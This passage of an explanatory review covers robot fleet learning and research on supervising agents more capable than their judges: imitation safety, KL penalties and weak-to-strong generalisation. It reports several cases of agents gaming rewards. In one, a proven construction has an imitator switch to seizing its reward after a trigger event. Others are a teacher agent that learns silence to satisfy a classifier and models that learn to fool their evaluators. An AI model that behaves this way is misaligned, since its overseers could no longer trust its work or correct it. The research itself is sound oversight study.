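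Experts' corrections produced most of the improvement, but the last stage removed about six in seven of the remaining failures. The final policies did better than the human average on every task. People varied widely, from 5 to 19 successes in 20 attempts at packing the phone, whereas the policy in the last stage copied only successful attempts.

The comparison with RECAP is less informative because the two methods used very different amounts of data. For the phone-packing task, RECAP used 978 episodes from the correction stage and 458 new ones in a single round of training. The 96 robots collected 9,834 episodes in one day.

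### How a failure finds a useful success

Copying successes had achieved little in the 2024 study with socks and oven mitts. Collective Experience Learning uses failures to choose which successes to practise. Suppose a robot fails to put the lid on the phone box:

1. A person labels the attempt as a failure. The system takes a clip of up to three seconds that ends a third of a second before the recording does.
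2. It describes each frame by features of the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.
3. It searches the fleet's recent successes for the stretch that best matches the clip, and allows for differences in speed.
4. It takes the ten closest matches, which may come from other robots, and extends each by a second at both ends.
5. It raises the priority of the actions in these stretches, and training draws examples in proportion to their priority.

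Each training example is a sequence of 30 actions, about one second long. After each search, its priority w becomes

0.88 w + the share of the sequence that lies within a match,

added up if several matches overlap. A new example starts at 0.5. If two searches in a row each return it once in full, its priority rises to 1.44 and then 2.27. If neither returns it, its priority falls to 0.44 and then 0.39. The first example is then nearly six times as likely to appear in training. The robot never copies the failed actions.

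*Learning from Fleet Experience* uses a simplified model to explain why this could help. In the model, a task has several independent stages, and stage k fails with probability φ_k. The chance of completing the task is the product of all the (1 − φ_k). A small update on a successful example from stage k raises that chance by an amount proportional to φ_k². An example from a stage that fails 20% of the time therefore raises it four times as much as one from a stage that fails 10% of the time.

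When 16 robots learned to pack phones, retrieval raised their success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%. The rate instead fell to 64.2% when the researchers drew examples evenly from all the successes, and to 57.5% when they used retrieval but did not extend the matches by a second at each end. It also ended below its starting point when they made the method forget old priorities faster or update the robots' policy more often, so the method seems sensitive to its settings.

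### What happened as the fleet grew

The researchers repeated the second and third stages with different numbers of robots. The table shows success rates for the three hardest tasks.

| Task and source of training data | Starting policy | 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots | 32 robots | 96 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger: corrections | 15.8% | 0.8% | 59.2% | 59.2% | – | – | – |
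| Charger: fleet successes | 60.0% | – | 90.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | – | – |
| Stool: corrections | 63.3% | 1.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% | – | – |
| Stool: fleet successes | 81.7% | – | – | 75.0% | 92.5% | 93.3% | – |
| Phone packing: corrections | 1.7% | 1.7% | 32.5% | 65.0% | 67.5% | – | – |
| Phone packing: fleet successes | 79.2% | – | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 98.3% |

Learning from corrections levelled off with the charger and the phone, and got worse with the stool. On the two easier tasks, it was still improving at eight robots, the largest fleet tested. With a single robot, corrections could ruin the policy, perhaps because the policy adapted to that robot and its operator and then failed on the test robots.

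Learning from fleet successes improved more steadily. When the fleet grew from 16 to 96 robots on the phone-packing task, failures fell from 16 to 2 in 120 trials. But small fleets could lower performance. With eight robots, success fell below its starting level on both the stool and phone tasks, and with two robots it fell from 60% to 40% on the charger task. A small fleet may not have collected varied enough successes to provide close matches for its failures. Retrieval would then return the closest success available, even if it showed little about how to avoid the mistake.

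Corrections may have stopped helping because operators could not watch more robots. In the successful phone-packing attempts from the correction stage, people controlled 58% of the recorded steps. By the load formula, 16 robots running continuously at that rate would need more than nine people at the controls.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* presents limited attention only as a possible explanation, however, and the experiment doesn't establish it as the cause. The researchers did not vary the number of operators while keeping the number of robots fixed, or report how many operators there were. More operators may also bring more varied habits, which could make the corrections harder to copy. Additional corrections were still useful for phone packing, where combining the correction data from all runs brought success to 79.2%, compared with 67.5% for the 16-robot run. On the other two tasks,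 combining the data added less than two points.

The two sets of curves differ in starting policy as well as data source, because learning from fleet successes began with the policy that the corrections had already improved. Each robot also collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets always had more data. A few robots that practised for longer might have done as well.

### What people still did

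People in the 96-robot run watched for safety problems, labelled every attempt and reset every scene, but gave no corrections. The run lasted nearly seven hours, excluding the lunch break, and the robots finished about 24 attempts a minute. If labelling and resetting took half a minute per attempt, that work alone would fully occupy 12 people. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving, and much of the time robots stood still went on resets.

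By this stage, steering the robots may not have been the largest demand on people's time. In new data collected for RECAP with the same starting policy, people controlled only 4.5% of the steps in the phone task. At that rate, 65 active robots would need about three people to steer them. Human gating also requires a skilled operator to watch each robot and be ready to take over, and removing that requirement may save more labor. ARMADA's failure detector reduces the need to watch, but a person still has to take the controls when it detects a failure.

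Breakdowns also become routine in a fleet of this size. The run had 30 faults on 22 robots, and some part of the fleet failed every 22 minutes on average. The researchers' software restarted only the affected robot, so the fleet lost 1.3% of its time to faults. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet for five minutes, their model predicts that 96 robots would have had 81% of their time left for practice, and 1,024 robots would have had only 29%.

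Software could take over the labelling, but in this method its errors would mainly affect the attempts marked as failures. Suppose a classifier is wrong 15% of the time, like the one that judged folded socks in 2024, and the robots succeed in 79% of attempts. Only about 4% of the attempts it accepted as successes would really be failures, a much lower share than with the socks. But about 40% of the attempts it marked as failures would really be successes, so many of the searches would start from clips in which nothing had gone wrong.

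## Does the approach hold when experts cannot judge the agent's work?

So far, experts have both shown the agent what to do and judged what it did. One person can do both for a simple task, since anyone who can put a plug into a socket can also see whether a robot has done it. On harder tasks, people can often judge work that they could not demonstrate. Eventually, an agent's work may become too long or too advanced for people even to judge.

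### How each job gets harder

Demonstrations are the first part of the approach to stop helping, because an agent that only copies an expert rarely outperforms that expert. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that demonstrations also have to come from experts, while non-experts can often give feedback. Long tasks also make demonstrations slow to collect. One person could record a one-minute assembly 50 times in less than an hour, but would need about two years to record a two-week project 50 times.

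People's judgements stay useful for longer than their demonstrations, and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) bases a plan for supervising AI researchers on this. Demonstrations would take the agent to roughly human level, people's judgements would take it further, and AI assistants that help people judge might take it further still.

But judging also takes longer as tasks grow. The 5,500 comparisons per game in the 2017 Atari experiment take about six hours. If each comparison meant spending four hours reading two reports, the same number would take 22,000 hours, or about 11 working years. Judgements also become less reliable. Leike gives the example of deciding whether an agent harmed anyone at any point in a long series of actions. An agent trained on the judgements of someone who misses such harm can learn to exploit those mistakes, much as the Atari agents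 exploited faulty reward models.

On some office work, agents already outperform the people who might teach them. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), 21 people each did eight tasks, four alone and four with an AI assistant, and scored 39.1% alone and 59.6% with the assistant. In a second study, with 33 people, even those who had the assistant did worse than the best models at every level of difficulty, although the assistant could not open some of the files they needed. No agent learned from these people, so neither study tested a way for people to supervise agents more capable than themselves.

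### Why an imitator might be safer

An agent that only imitates people inherits their limits, which may be an advantage. One version of the idea is to record a group of people working at a computer, train a model to predict what they do, then freeze the model and run many fast copies of it. The copies would get more done than the group, but they would do the kinds of things the group would do.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a highly capable imitator of people should be very unlikely to take total control over humanity and let it die out. No person has ever gained such control, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An agent that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, whereas training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people.

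They also answer six objections. One, which they attribute to David Krueger, is that "achieve this goal as well as possible" may be a simpler description of human behaviour than "achieve it as a person would", so the imitator might learn to pursue goals without human restraint. Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data is full of people who are plainly not doing as well as possible, and that a model capable of taking over the world could distinguish their behaviour from the best possible behaviour.

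Another objection is that part of the network might develop its own goals and imitate people only until training ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would have no evidence that its choices affect anything beyond the current prediction. They also argue that its only useful contribution during training would be to let the imitation through. A fixed setting could do that just as well, so further training would tend to gradually remove the part. They concede that this second argument depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

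The argument has a gap, because there is no data on what a person would do with total power over humanity, which nobody has held. Some people might well abuse it. Imitation is therefore safest when the imitator has no more power than the people in its data. A very large number of fast copies of the imitator could together have more power than that.

### Learning that continues after imitation

The safety argument covers only imitation. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider dangerous. Training makes those agents as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Most methods in the earlier sections start with imitation and then add reinforcement learning. Suppose people play *Pac-Man* and always spare the ghosts. An agent cloned from them would spare the ghosts too, but if it then practised to raise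 its score, it would soon learn to eat them.

Developers could avoid this by never adding the second stage, but that may sacrifice too much ability. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a 2026 post, argues that imitation cannot reproduce the way people learn over weeks and months, because learning changes a person's brain while a trained imitator's weights stay fixed. The accompanying discussion gives the example of a language model that has never seen any linear algebra and receives a textbook on it. A person would gradually come to understand the book, but the model would have to make sense of it afresh each time it produced a token.

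Other participants reply that a model can write notes to itself and build on them, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write more useful ones. Reinforcement learning brings back the problem, because the model would then learn from something other than human behaviour. If imitation can't produce open-ended learning, developers who want it will add another kind of training, and the assurance from imitation will no longer apply.

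### A penalty for moving away from the imitator

A common reply is to let the agent practise but hold it close to the imitator. If π is the agent's policy and β the imitator's, training maximises

expected reward − λ KL(π‖β),

KL(π‖β) = Σ_a π(a) log(π(a) / β(a)).

The second line is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over all possible actions a and weighted by λ. The divergence for a whole episode is the sum of the divergences at each step, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. If the agent always takes an action that the imitator would take once in 22,000 cases, the divergence is about 10 nats. If the imitator would never take that action, the divergence is infinite, so no amount of reward can make up for it. Developers of language models commonly use this penalty, with a model that predicts human text as β.

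Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can fail because the imitator, β, is only a learned prediction of what the demonstrator, τ, would do. Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain harmful action, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance because the data doesn't rule it out. This error adds only about 0.01 nats to KL(τ‖β), the measure that imitation training reduces. An agent, π, that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty. Yet its divergence from the demonstrator, KL(π‖τ), is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action the demonstrator never takes.

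Reinforcement learning makes this worse by searching for such errors. Cohen and colleagues prove it for an idealised imitator that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight:

1. Take any program that has predicted the demonstrator well so far.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until some simple event that has never happened before, such as the first message received in 2031. After that, it pursues nearly the highest possible reward.
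3. Both programs have made the same predictions, so the existing data cannot favour one over the other.
4. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it keeps 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
5. Once the event happens, the agent can therefore switch to pursuing reward at a total cost of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

The extra length is

Δ = K(reward) + K(event) + K(target) + d,

where K is the length of the shortest program that describes something. The target is a number that sets how much reward to aim for, and d is a constant. If Δ were only 20, the switch would cost about 14 nats, whether the agent then acted for an hour or a year. The demonstrator's good behaviour doesn't appear in the formula. More demonstrations help only by using up simple events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest event yet to happen becomes more complex extraordinarily slowly. The result is dangerous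 if, as they assume, the surest way to get nearly the highest reward is to take control of the reward itself.

Nobody can build this idealised imitator, so they also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and a classifier rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's part and served as β. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a strict limit on its total divergence.

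With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because silence became likely once the pattern had begun. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent shifted towards silence but couldn't fully establish it. When another language model compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time.

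Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the 10-nat agent was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. The experiment combined a model of human text with exploration, but used no demonstrations of good teaching and no human judges. It shows that a small divergence can permit odd behaviour, but it doesn't show an agent waiting for a new event and then seizing control.

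### An imitator that asks for help

Their proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model predicts that an expert facing a tilted plug would lift it 90% of the time and push it 10% of the time, and another predicts 70% and 30%. The cautious imitator would lift the plug 70% of the time, push it 10% of the time, and ask for help the remaining 20%.

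If the set includes the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already shown that such an imitator asks for help less and less often. The sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite, so its probability of asking can reach 10% on only a finite number of steps.

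As of the 2024 paper, nobody had found a practical way to compute this imitator. The imitator also needs a demonstrator who knows what to do, and if a task is beyond the expert, they may have no good answer when the agent asks for help. One participant in the online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objects that the plan works only until you want the AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another suggests that rewards may cover more than demonstrations can, since a person could reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. But that person would need to be able to tell whether the cure works and what else the agent did to achieve it.

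### Weaker supervisors for stronger models

Researchers often study judges who know less than the agent by using a small language model in place of the person. In the original 2023 experiments, a small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, and a larger model trained on those imperfect labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that GPT-4 trained on labels from GPT-2 outperformed GPT-2 on language tasks. However, Leike reports little such improvement when the task was to predict which answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model. These experiments used fixed labels, so they did not test a mixture of demonstrations and exploration.

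In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the stronger model often performed worse than its supervisors when the data differed from its training data. Their method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each of several weak models, and it beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data. They tested it on image classification, text classification and preference learning, again without combining demonstrations and exploration. An agent that explores creates this kind of shift itself, because it moves towards behaviour its supervisors have not seen.

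Three other studies include exploration:

- Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, combine a weak teacher's guidance with the student's own reinforcement learning. The student surpasses the teacher and needs fewer updates than with earlier methods. This is a mixture of expert guidance and exploration, but a reliable program checks the answers.
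- *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a model of 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, then transfers the resulting change in its behaviour to a 7-billion-parameter model. This worked better than training the large model directly for the same number of reinforcement-learning steps. The comparison did not add expert demonstrations, so it did not test the mixture.
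- In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), a strong model learns from a weak model's successes and failures. The weak model does the exploring, so this is not a test of whether an agent can practise its way past its teacher.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the mixture with a poor judge in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They weakened the reward in reinforcement learning by replacing some correct answers in the answer key with the model's own most common wrong answer. On maths and science, Qwen models still improved when 70% of the answers were wrong, while Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. Another test had no answer key and rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved at first on science, then collapsed after about 500 steps because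 it had learned to give the same answer every time.

The researchers then tried to improve Llama 3.2 3B with demonstrations. They fine-tuned it on 43,500 maths problems, using either full reasoning or just the final solutions, before applying reinforcement learning under three kinds of weak supervision.

| Supervision during practice | After solutions only | After full reasoning | After extra maths pretraining and full reasoning |
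|---|---|---|---|
| Only eight problems | No real gain | Modest gain | Largest gain |
| 70% of answers wrong | No real gain | No real gain | Largest gain |
| Majority vote, no answer key | No real gain | Modest gain | Largest gain |

The extra pretraining used about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Good demonstrations can therefore make practice less sensitive to a bad judge's errors, but in the hardest case they were not enough by themselves, and neither was variety in the model's attempts. Llama's attempts had been more varied than Qwen's, but its reasoning often did not support its answers.

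These results may not carry over to human judges. The researchers kept only demonstrations with correct final answers, so they needed a reliable answer key for that stage. The wrong answers were also spread at random across problems, whereas people make more mistakes on problems they find hardest.

### People judging with AI help

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people and an AI judge better together. More than 420 people recruited online answered questions from a set of 1,886 about facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and deception. On the questions used for the main comparison, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and GPT-5-mini's 68.9%. Software that chose between the two according to their confidence reached 69.3%. Its possible gain over the AI alone was small because people were right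 and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

The team also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the AI was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of 122. People improved by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. So the help mostly led people to accept correct suggestions and did little to help them catch mistakes.

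One study split questions into parts and sent people the parts the AI was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on long texts and 18 on a very hard exam, with at most 30 questions of each kind. It made no difference on any of the three sets of questions about deception. The study did not train an agent, so it did not test combining expert demonstrations with exploration.

Splitting may also leave the hardest judgements just as hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI is secretly working against its developers. Human experts may disagree about this even when it is the only question left. The paper makes an argument about existing methods and does not test the mixture.

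Experts can still help when none of them knows the whole answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), specialists rule out a wrong option instead of choosing the right one. Suppose each question has four options and the specialist is equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong ones. The AI's wrong answers will then match the ruled-out option about a third of the time, so if 10% of all its answers match, about 30% are wrong. The study combines these judgements with a few ordinary labels that give the right answer, but it does not combine demonstrations with exploration.

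Training can also make work easier to check. At OpenAI, Leike and colleagues trained one model to solve school maths problems convincingly, another to give convincing wrong solutions, and a small model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged them faster and more accurately. When a model was trained only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. Practice that improves an agent can thus make its work harder to supervise. The more checkable model performed well below the level it could otherwise have reached, and its training relied on known answers. A separate model that pointed out bugs in code found more of them than ChatGPT did, but its effect on people's accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

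*Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) proposes a way to combine demonstrations and exploration on work that one person cannot judge. Many copies of a model work together to evaluate an answer, and the model learns both by imitating the group and by seeking its approval. The post suggests combining the two in a way similar to DQfD, and warns that repeated updates could take the model far from the original human demonstrators. A commenter adds that with long training, the model would probably learn to give answers that fool the group.

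None of these experiments gave an agent human demonstrations, let it practise, and had people judge work they could not reliably check, so the approach is untested under those conditions. Researchers could test it with what Leike calls sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise the agent and experts grade the result afterwards. When no one is more expert than the judges, researchers could plant flaws in the agent's work and count how many the judges find, although planted flaws may be easier to spot than the agent's own.
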